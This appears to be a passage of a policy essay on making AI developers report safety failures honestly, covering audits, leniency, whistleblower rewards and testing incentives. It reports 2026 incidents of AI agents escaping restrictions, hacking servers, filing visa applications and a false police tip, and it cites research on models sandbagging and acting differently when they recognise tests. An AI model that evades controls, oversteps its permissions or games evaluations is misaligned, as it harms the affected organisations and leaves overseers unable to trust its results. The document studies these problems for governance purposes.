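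Legal rewards for passing an audit could make the bias worse. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot in Connecticut under which certification by an approved verifier would help a company in court. It also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under such schemes. The more legal protection a certificate provides, the more a developer would pay for one that is easy to get. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance, under which insurers would risk their own money.

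Pooled payment could keep most of the advantages of private auditing without letting developers choose their auditors. Each developer would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the agency would assign an accredited private firm at random and pay it from the fund. At the $5 million per audit assumed earlier, 24 audits would cost $120 million a year, or $15 million per developer. The money would still attract firms, which could hire specialists and develop better tests. They would compete for accreditation and accuracy bonuses instead of for a developer's favour. More auditors wanted to join the Gujarat experiment than it could use, which is an encouraging sign that firms would take part.

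Audits of frontier AI would be harder to organise this way. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and standard ways to measure pollution, whereas an AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. A three-year assignment that the developer could neither end nor renew would spread that cost without giving the auditor a reason to please the developer. The agency would have to exclude firms that had recently worked for the developer, which could leave very few candidates.

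Developers might also reward auditors outside the pool. The developer in the running example loses $1.2 billion if an auditor exposes a false report, so it could offer the auditor a consulting contract or a senior job worth far more than the auditor's licence. Heavier fines would make the developer willing to pay more. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and audit firms in either direction. These rules would make a delayed reward harder to arrange, but if only three firms could do the work, a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them, whichever one the lottery picked. The agency would therefore still need a few expert staff of its own to repeat a random share of the audits.

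## Rewards for disclosing failures, for developers and for their employees

A developer and its staff usually know about a failure long before an auditor could. An agency can encourage them to report it by reducing the penalty for developers that come forward, and by protecting or paying employees who reveal what their employer has hidden.

### When reporting costs less than silence

Suppose the developer in the running example skipped a required safeguard and its agents escaped from a test. If it leaves the escape out of its next safety report, the report is false by omission and the expected penalty is $150 million. The agency offers a reduced fine, R, for self-disclosure, meaning that the developer reports its own failure before the agency has found it. If disclosure has no other costs, the developer comes forward when

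R < p × d × F,

so a reduced fine of $149 million is just low enough.

That is 88% less than the full fine of $1.2 billion, but *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed why such a discount need not weaken deterrence. Deterrence depends on what the developer expects to pay when it decides whether to install the safeguard. It expects to lose $150 million if it would hide an escape and $149 million if it would report one. If the safeguard costs $90 million and would certainly prevent the escape, installing it is cheaper either way.

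A larger discount can change that decision. If R were $30 million, the developer could skip the safeguard, let the escape happen, report it and save $60 million. The agency would get an honest report of the escape, but a higher fine would have prevented it.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves the cost of finding violations that people report, and those who report face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. A cautious developer might accept a reduced fine slightly above $150 million to avoid the risk of paying $1.2 billion. But the agency still has to audit developers that report nothing. If it halved its audits, it would have to cut the reduced fine to below $75 million for developers to keep reporting, and they would then have less reason to prevent failures.

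The offer must also expire before the audit lottery. Once the agency has drawn a developer's report, the expected fine for silence rises to 0.5 × $1.2 billion, or $600 million. A developer that could still confess for $149 million after the draw would wait, confess only if the agency drew its report, and expect to pay about $37 million.

### Lawsuits, lost customers and halted releases

Disclosure usually costs more than the fine. Let K be the cost of the lawsuits and lost customers that follow once a failure becomes known, whether the developer reports it or the agency finds it. Reporting costs R + K, and silence costs an average of pd(F + K), so the developer reports only when

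R < pdF − (1 − pd)K.

If K is $100 million, the highest reduced fine at which the developer still reports falls from $150 million to $62.5 million. If K is above about $171 million, the developer stays silent even if the agency waives the fine entirely.

A halted release is a bigger obstacle to reporting, because a silent developer keeps the profit from an early release even if the agency catches it later. If reporting costs the developer the $200 million release and silence costs it an expected $150 million, the agency would have to pay it $50 million to report. Leniency is therefore better suited to past incidents than to test results that would keep a product off the market. To get developers to report such results, the agency has to raise the expected penalty for silence.

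Governments can lower K by law. In the US, a price-fixing cartel member that wins leniency and helps the victims recover their losses pays only the damages it caused, instead of the triple damages that antitrust law otherwise allows. AI developers have no similar protection, and California has cited OpenAI's own count of its control failures in its lawsuit against the company. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), companies that share information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't as long as reporting is mostly voluntary.

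### Evidence from factories, pilots and cartels

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, has offered this kind of discount since 1995. Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that the agency's Audit Policy reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a facility discovers through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days. The discount applies to the punitive part of the fine, and the EPA can still recover what the company saved by breaking the law.

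*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Earlier research had found no such link, so the evidence is mixed. But the 2008 result fits the theory, since a discount is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be caught.

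The facilities that disclosed also seem to have complied better afterwards, and regulators inspected them less (Toffel and Short 2008, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*). Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's later finding that companies that promised to police themselves complied better only under certain conditions. They were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had poor records.

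*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA found, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively trivial, often a failure to file paperwork. An AI agency that judged its leniency policy by the number of disclosures could count many late forms as a success while developers kept quiet about escaped agents.

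US aviation keeps the collection of safety reports separate from punishment. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident, or the pilot had another violation in the previous five years.

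Pilots and other aviation staff have since filed well over a million reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each goal. They also cite an estimate that the FAA's channels capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, but pilots have little reason to hide these collisions.

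Removing names from reports protects AI developers less well than it protects pilots, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft but only a few companies train frontier models. A description of an unusual incident could identify the company even without its name. An AI agency could still keep the reports from its own enforcement staff, but it would then have to choose between learning from a serious violation and punishing it.

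The evidence from cartels is more encouraging. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has automatically given full amnesty to the first cartel member that confesses before an investigation begins. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), found that discoveries of cartels rose soon after the change and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, he used a model to estimate that the detection rate rose by 62% and the formation rate fell by 59%.

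Leniency programs for cartels rely on each member's fear that another will confess first. A developer hiding its own failure has no such partner, but its employees, and sometimes victims, could report the failure before it does.

### How quickly developers gave notice in 2026

Several developers disclosed incidents in 2026, and the intervals varied widely.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When others learned of it |
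|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal | June | Unclear | After OpenAI's July disclosure |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Before 30 July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaches another system | January | After the July review | September |
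| Claude submits 20 visa applications | May to August | Late September | October |
| Claude sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Police on 7 October; public on 9 October |

OpenAI went public only a day after concluding, according to its own technical report, that its agents had probably carried out the attack, but Hugging Face had made its own disclosure five days before OpenAI did.

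The Australian case is less clear. The breach of the Medicare statistics portal came to light at least three weeks after it happened, and only after the Hugging Face disclosure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office. LawAI also describes an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

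Anthropic found its first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that it believed had involved internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this scan missed a batch of transcripts and that a wider one found the January breach. A developer can therefore disclose everything it has found and still leave out an incident several months old.

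Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a tip on a police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The website filtered the tip out as spam. Anthropic explained in a report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

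Anthropic took 72 days after the tip to notice what its model had done, and the call to the police came nine days later. A reward for prompt disclosure could have shortened only those nine days. A regulator would have to require better monitoring of the tests to shorten the first 72.

Anthropic also briefed the White House on the incidents involving government bodies and notified each agency, according to Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*. Most of the visa applications were months old by then. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one on a State Department website.

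### What developers had to report

The Hugging Face attack may not have triggered any reporting duty under state law. SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically, though only SB 53 was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in.

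The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, but it is arguable whether they deceived OpenAI or used every available means to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape, so the attack probably meets the testing condition. Arnold and Llerena think the catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to satisfy. State officials said the incident fell below California's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

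Under this definition, the developer must judge how dangerous an incident was before the state has the facts. If the incident qualifies, the developer need only give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. Under SB 53, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Governor Newsom has since ordered officials to recommend a definition that covers such losses of control. LawAI proposes a list of observable events that developers would have to report even if no one was harmed, such as a model circumventing its controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack. It would then be hard for a developer to argue that a model's escape was not serious enough to report. LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting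 incidents.

The EU's duty is broader, but its scope is also uncertain. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI doubts that a hacked server counts as harm to property, since "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court. The code sets a deadline of five days for an initial report.

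The Act may also exclude models that a developer has not placed on the EU market. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, also took part. That probably gave the EU a clearer claim to a report. OpenAI notified the AI Office. Developers might not have to report an incident involving only internal models, so LawAI suggests that the AI Office also reward reporting. The office could treat providers that report every incident as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of imposing sanctions.

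American federal law imposed no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour as of mid-September, according to CNA. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, but a developer could reasonably decide that a police tip caught by a spam filter was not material.

In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents and repair the damage. It called this "a critical national security obligation", as WBUR's *Why did an Anthropic AI model file a fake homicide report?* (2026) reports. The task force warned in its statement that it would not tolerate late reports but didn't specify any penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.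 If the government hasn't announced the consequences of reporting a failure or of staying silent, a developer that discovers one can't compare them.

At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* says that the task force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days to make recommendations. On 16 October, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance that includes notifying the government, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance defines an incident much more broadly than the state laws do, as significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition would cover the Hugging Face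 attack without proof of deception or catastrophic risk.

An international agency would depend on national rules like these. In September the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that neither government yet gets the information it would need from its own companies. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that on 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a smaller start, in which interested countries would agree on common categories of incident and then explore how to exchange information securely. Wong wants near misses included, as they are in aviation.

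### How employees change the calculation

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee reports the false report in the running example and provides proof, independently of any audit. The developer escapes only if both the audit and the employee fail to expose it, which happens with probability 0.875 × 0.9 = 0.7875. The chance of detection rises to 21.25%, and the expected penalty becomes

0.2125 × $1.2 billion = $255 million.

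Lying is no longer profitable, although the agency has not added an audit or raised the fine. A chance of just under 5% that an insider would report the lie would have been enough.

Developers also have more reason to disclose their own failures. A developer that would lose a $200 million release by reporting would previously have stayed silent however large the discount on its fine. It would now report if the reduced fine were below $55 million.

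The gain depends on employees reporting failures that an audit would miss. If they reported only failures that an audit would have exposed anyway, the expected penalty would stay at $150 million. The gain also depends on how many employees know about a failure. If 20 know and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. If only three know, the chance is about 1.5%. A dishonest developer therefore has a reason to keep safety results within a small team, which might also make its safety work worse.

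### Protection and anonymous channels

Employees who report misconduct often suffer for it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States. In 82% of the cases where employees spoke out under their own names, they said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that they reasonably believe their employer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an escaped agent would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. If the definition of an incident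 excludes the escape, hiding it may not be illegal. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI in a letter to protect employees who report "unlawful or harmful conduct", according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The word "harmful" would cover that engineer, but the letter can't give the engineer a right to sue.

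Protection from dismissal may not be enough for employees who hold much of their wealth in company shares. In 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the condition. A safety agency would need rules that protect employees' shares as well as their salaries.

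Anonymity helps because an employer can't punish someone it can't identify. SB 53 requires larger developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the person who reported. The EU's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025, with encryption that lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. But the details of a report can still reveal who wrote it, for example if it describes a meeting that only three people attended.

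### Paying for information

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays employees and others whose original information leads to a successful case. Under a 2010 law, they receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion.

Dyck and colleagues found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where another US law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

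A reward tied to penalties can't compensate a well-paid researcher unless the penalties are large. In the running example, an award of 10% of the penalty would be $120 million. For an employee who stood to lose $5 million in shares and future salary, and who gave the report a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected reward would be $12 million. Under SB 53, the same scheme would pay nothing, because one maximum penalty of $1 million would not exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without a threshold, 30% of that penalty would be only $300,000.

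A large reward can also tempt an employee to wait, since the penalty may grow as the violation gets worse. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI agency would need to be stricter because the harm may be irreversible. It could also encourage employees to warn their managers first. Under the SEC's rules, if an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report when deciding an award. If an AI agency copied this rule with a much shorter period and gave leniency only to developers that disclosed before an employee did, an internal warning would start a race between the developer and the employee to report to the agency, like the race among cartel members.

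### False reports, secrets and employees abroad

Like bug bounties, rewards for employees attract poor reports as well as good ones. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Sincere employees who have seen only part of a project will also make some mistaken reports. If mistaken reports led to wrongful penalties, they would weaken deterrence, as mistaken audits do. If an honest developer had a 1% chance of being wrongly penalized, the gap between the expected penalties for lying and for honesty would narrow from $255 million to $243 million.

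The agency could reduce this risk by treating a tip as a reason to look at records and never as proof. It should fund these investigations separately from its random audits. Otherwise a developer or a rival could use up the six audits by submitting plausible but baseless tips.

A report may also expose secrets, including instructions for misusing a dangerous capability. An employee can often avoid copying sensitive material by identifying the test run or incident ticket and letting an inspector retrieve the material. A 2016 US law gives people immunity under trade secret law when they confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. But the law refers to federal, state and local officials, so an employee who disclosed a secret to an international agency might not be protected.

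Employees abroad face greater risks. The SEC has paid people outside the United States, and in 2014 it awarded one of them more than $30 million. That same year, a US appeals court ruled that the 2010 law did not protect a Siemens employee in China from retaliation there. An international agency could pay an informant almost anywhere, but it couldn't order a foreign employer to reinstate an informant it had fired.

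A government might treat an employee's report to the agency as a crime. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, described its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him from Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could require member states not to punish people who report to the agency, but employees would have to trust their own government to keep that promise when a report embarrassed it.

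## When a developer avoids finding out

Leniency and rewards for employees can reveal only what somebody at the developer already knows. A developer that never tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon can truthfully report that it has no evidence that the model can. The report is truthful because it matches what the developer believes, but it may be inaccurate about what the model can do. Penalties and audits reward truthfulness, so a developer can satisfy them by not testing.

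Suppose the developer in the running example hasn't run the test yet. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the test would reveal a dangerous capability, and it must report whatever it finds. A dangerous result would cost it the $200 million early release, so running the test costs it an average of

0.2 × $200 million = $40 million,

plus the price of the test. If it had no duty to report, it could run the test and keep a bad result to itself, and the $40 million loss would disappear.

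A developer expects to lose more by testing when it thinks its model is more likely to be dangerous. One that sees a 5% chance of danger expects to lose $10 million, and one that sees a 60% chance expects to lose $120 million. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to avoid testing the models that most need it.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Economists noticed this problem in consumer products. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows, in a model where testing is free, that a seller will avoid testing only if the law makes disclosure mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume a silent seller is hiding a bad result, and the unravelling described earlier leads sellers to test and publish. When the law forces sellers to publish what they know, buyers conclude that a silent seller never tested, so a seller who avoids testing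 can plead ignorance and be believed.

Testing usually costs money, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let that cost vary between firms. If h is the harm a product is expected to cause and π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers know h, the value of a test under mandatory disclosure is

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]).

When disclosure is mandatory, the value of testing to a firm is its average profit if it learns and publishes the true risk, minus its profit if everyone assumes an average risk. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this value is positive, because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price. The value is higher under voluntary disclosure, where a firm can hide a bad result and buyers are more suspicious of firms that publish nothing. A duty to disclose therefore reduces testing but does not end it.

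The $40 million loss in the running example assumes that the developer has no use for the result. Let D be what the developer itself would lose, through lawsuits and departing customers, if it unknowingly released a dangerous model. If the test costs $2 million, it is worth running when

0.2 × (D − $200 million) > $2 million,

that is, when D exceeds $210 million. Developers also learn a good deal about their models for commercial reasons. A company that sells a programming model can hardly avoid finding out how well it spots software flaws, which is much of what a cyberattack requires. It has less commercial reason to learn whether a novice could use the model to make a pathogen, so ignorance is probably a greater risk there.

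Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandatory disclosure. He concludes that voluntary disclosure makes sellers investigate too much, since they can pay for an inspection and disclose only good results. But his model assumes that buyer and seller start with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop that assumption. In their example, a woman who has owned and lived in her house for ten years suspects that there is water under the foundations. If she must disclose a surveyor's findings, she may decide not to hire one, so that buyers treat her house like any other uninspected house. Similarly, an AI developer that has watched its model throughout training may suspect a problem and avoid testing for it if it must disclose the results.

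Abolishing the duty to disclose would probably produce more tests, but the agency would hear mainly about the reassuring results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure is that more good news reaches buyers, which is little use to an agency that wants to hear about dangers. The better argument for voluntary disclosure is that a developer might privately fix the problems it finds. Bar-Gill and Porat show that voluntary disclosure can be the better rule when it leads sellers to make more improvements before a sale. But an agency deciding whether a model is safe to release can't rely on repairs it never hears about, so it would do better to keep the duty and give developers a separate reason to test.

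### Giving developers a reason to test

The most direct remedy is to require specified tests. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) recommends that a regulator either approve a system at once or require a trial of a stated size and use its results to decide on full release. In the paper's model, this achieves the best outcome for society. Charging developers for the harm they cause does not, because developers may be too optimistic and the regulator can't see what they believe. But the model treats the trial's results as public, and it doesn't cover a developer that runs the trial badly or conceals the outcome.

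Required tests, like required fields in a report, cover only the dangers their designers thought of. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules made bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and did not make them test how long the brake cables last. A list of AI tests would become outdated faster than one for bicycles. Developers would also have to pay for each added test, whether or not the danger was plausible. At $2 million a test, one more test for each of the 24 reports would cost them $48 million a year.

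Alternatively, the agency could treat a missing test as a bad result. The developer would then lose the $200 million release for certain if it didn't test, and only $40 million on average if it did, so testing would leave it $160 million better off, less the price of the test. This rule would cost the agency almost nothing, but it would block some harmless models for which nobody has yet devised a good test. It would also encourage weak tests, because a test that detects only half of dangerous models would satisfy the rule and cut the developer's expected loss from $40 million to $20 million.

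The agency would therefore have to require a test and also set the standard for passing it. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

Liability for what a developer should have known works by raising D. A court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have run the test, and if so, ignorance would be no defence. Some existing laws already cover careless statements as well as deliberate lies. But how strongly liability encourages testing depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. If an optimistic developer puts the chance at 2% instead of 20%, D must exceed $300 million before the $2 million test is worthwhile. Courts would also have to judge after an accident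 what had been foreseeable before it, which could lead cautious developers to pay for useless tests that look good in court.

In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was, removes the problem. Buyers know they will be compensated, so bad news doesn't reduce sales, and a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing. This result doesn't easily apply to an AI agency, because the developer in the running example fears a delayed release more than a loss of customers. A developer also couldn't compensate everyone after a catastrophe.

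A subsidy covering the $2 million price of the test would not be enough to get the developer to test voluntarily, because the developer would still face the $40 million expected loss. The agency would have to pay it more than $42 million, or about $1 billion a year for 24 reports.

If the agency ran the tests itself, a developer could no longer avoid learning about a danger by not testing for it. But the agency would need early access to the model, secure computers and scarce specialists, and developers might leave the testing to it. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) shows that a regulator's tests can displace tests by rival firms and even reduce the effort firms put into complying. Agency-run tests are therefore most useful for dangers that a developer has no commercial reason to investigate.

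Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a rule that requires disclosure only after the sale. This encourages more investigation than a rule requiring disclosure before the sale, because bad news no longer prevents the sale. An agency might adapt the rule for models that a developer runs on its own servers and can withdraw. The rule would be dangerous for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't recall the copies.

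### When the model misleads the test

A developer can also run every test in good faith and still get the wrong answer. A dangerous model can look weak if it deliberately underperforms on a test, which is called sandbagging. A model can also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It can do so without changing its behaviour, so evidence of awareness isn't by itself evidence of sandbagging.

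Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest did best. The scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

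*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether the models respected warnings they met during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. Yet all six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

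The likely explanation is that the models misidentified the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model the purpose, whether right or wrong, made a significant difference, but telling it only that it was being tested did not. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

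Other evidence points the opposite way, which is more worrying for an agency. In a quick and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. That is only a correlation, and the study found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes.

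Anthropic's own audits also suggest that models are becoming more aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of audit transcripts, linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the company's safety results for the effect.

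More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 reasoned openly about being tested in between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real traffic. The rate in simulations of real use was much closer to the rate in real traffic. But this improvement may not last. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

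### Errors that a penalty can't correct

Suppose 20% of models like the developer's are dangerous, and a dangerous model hides its ability from the test 30% of the time. Harmless models always pass. The chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%.

If dangerous models hid their ability 80% of the time, the figure would be about 17%, and the developer would have learned almost nothing from the test.

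A larger fine can't make an honest developer's report of a clean result more accurate, because the developer doesn't know whether its model is among the 7% that are dangerous despite that result. Even if every hidden danger eventually came to light and the agency fined the developer regardless of fault, a $1.2 billion fine would cost it $84 million on average. It would still release the model, because it would gain $200 million by doing so. A fine above about $2.9 billion would stop the release, but it would stop 93 harmless models for every 7 dangerous ones. Heavy fines might encourage research into better tests, though not in time for this year's report. Auditing the transcripts wouldn't help either, because they are genuine.

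The case is different if the developer caused the sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors could deliberately train models to defeat tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer that did so and submitted the results would be filing a false report. But it could claim the model had learned to sandbag on its own, so auditors would need the training records to check.

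The agency can still ask developers to report how far they trust their results. A developer could estimate the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, instead of writing that it has none, and the agency might later score that estimate as a forecast. The developer could list the dangers it didn't test for and say how hard it tried to bring out the abilities it did test. It could also report how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, how it measured this, and whether the model behaved differently in real use. The method matters because safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness the researchers measured, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from tests of 37 open models.

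A developer could also check its own methods on models it had trained to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a similar exercise, in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify them. An informative report might then state that the model gave no harmful answers to 300 requests, that it appeared to suspect a test in 40% of them, and that the same checks had caught three of five models trained to hide their ability to give such answers. An auditor could verify each figure. If the developer knew about the 40% and left it out, the report would be false by omission, and the agency could penalize it like any other false report.

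Sometimes a developer can honestly report only that a test was inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. If the agency treated an inconclusive result as a pass, developers would have no reason to improve their tests. If it treated the result as a failure, they would press evaluators to reach a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. A limited release with close monitoring would avoid both extremes, but the developer would still lose some of its $200 million for admitting that it didn't know.

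## Comparing developers' reports and letting rivals challenge them

An agency may be unable to tell from one report whether a model is unusually safe or its developer is hiding something. But the agency in the running example receives reports from eight developers, so it can compare them. It could also let developers contest each other's reports, since rivals understand the technology and would profit from a competitor's delay.

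### What similar firms reveal

Yardstick comparison means judging one developer's report against the reports of similar developers. The idea comes from the regulation of monopolies. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) addresses the problem that a regulated monopoly usually has little incentive to reduce its costs. The regulator can't see how cheaply the firm could operate, and a firm allowed to charge whatever covers its costs gains nothing by saving money. The paper proposes basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms.

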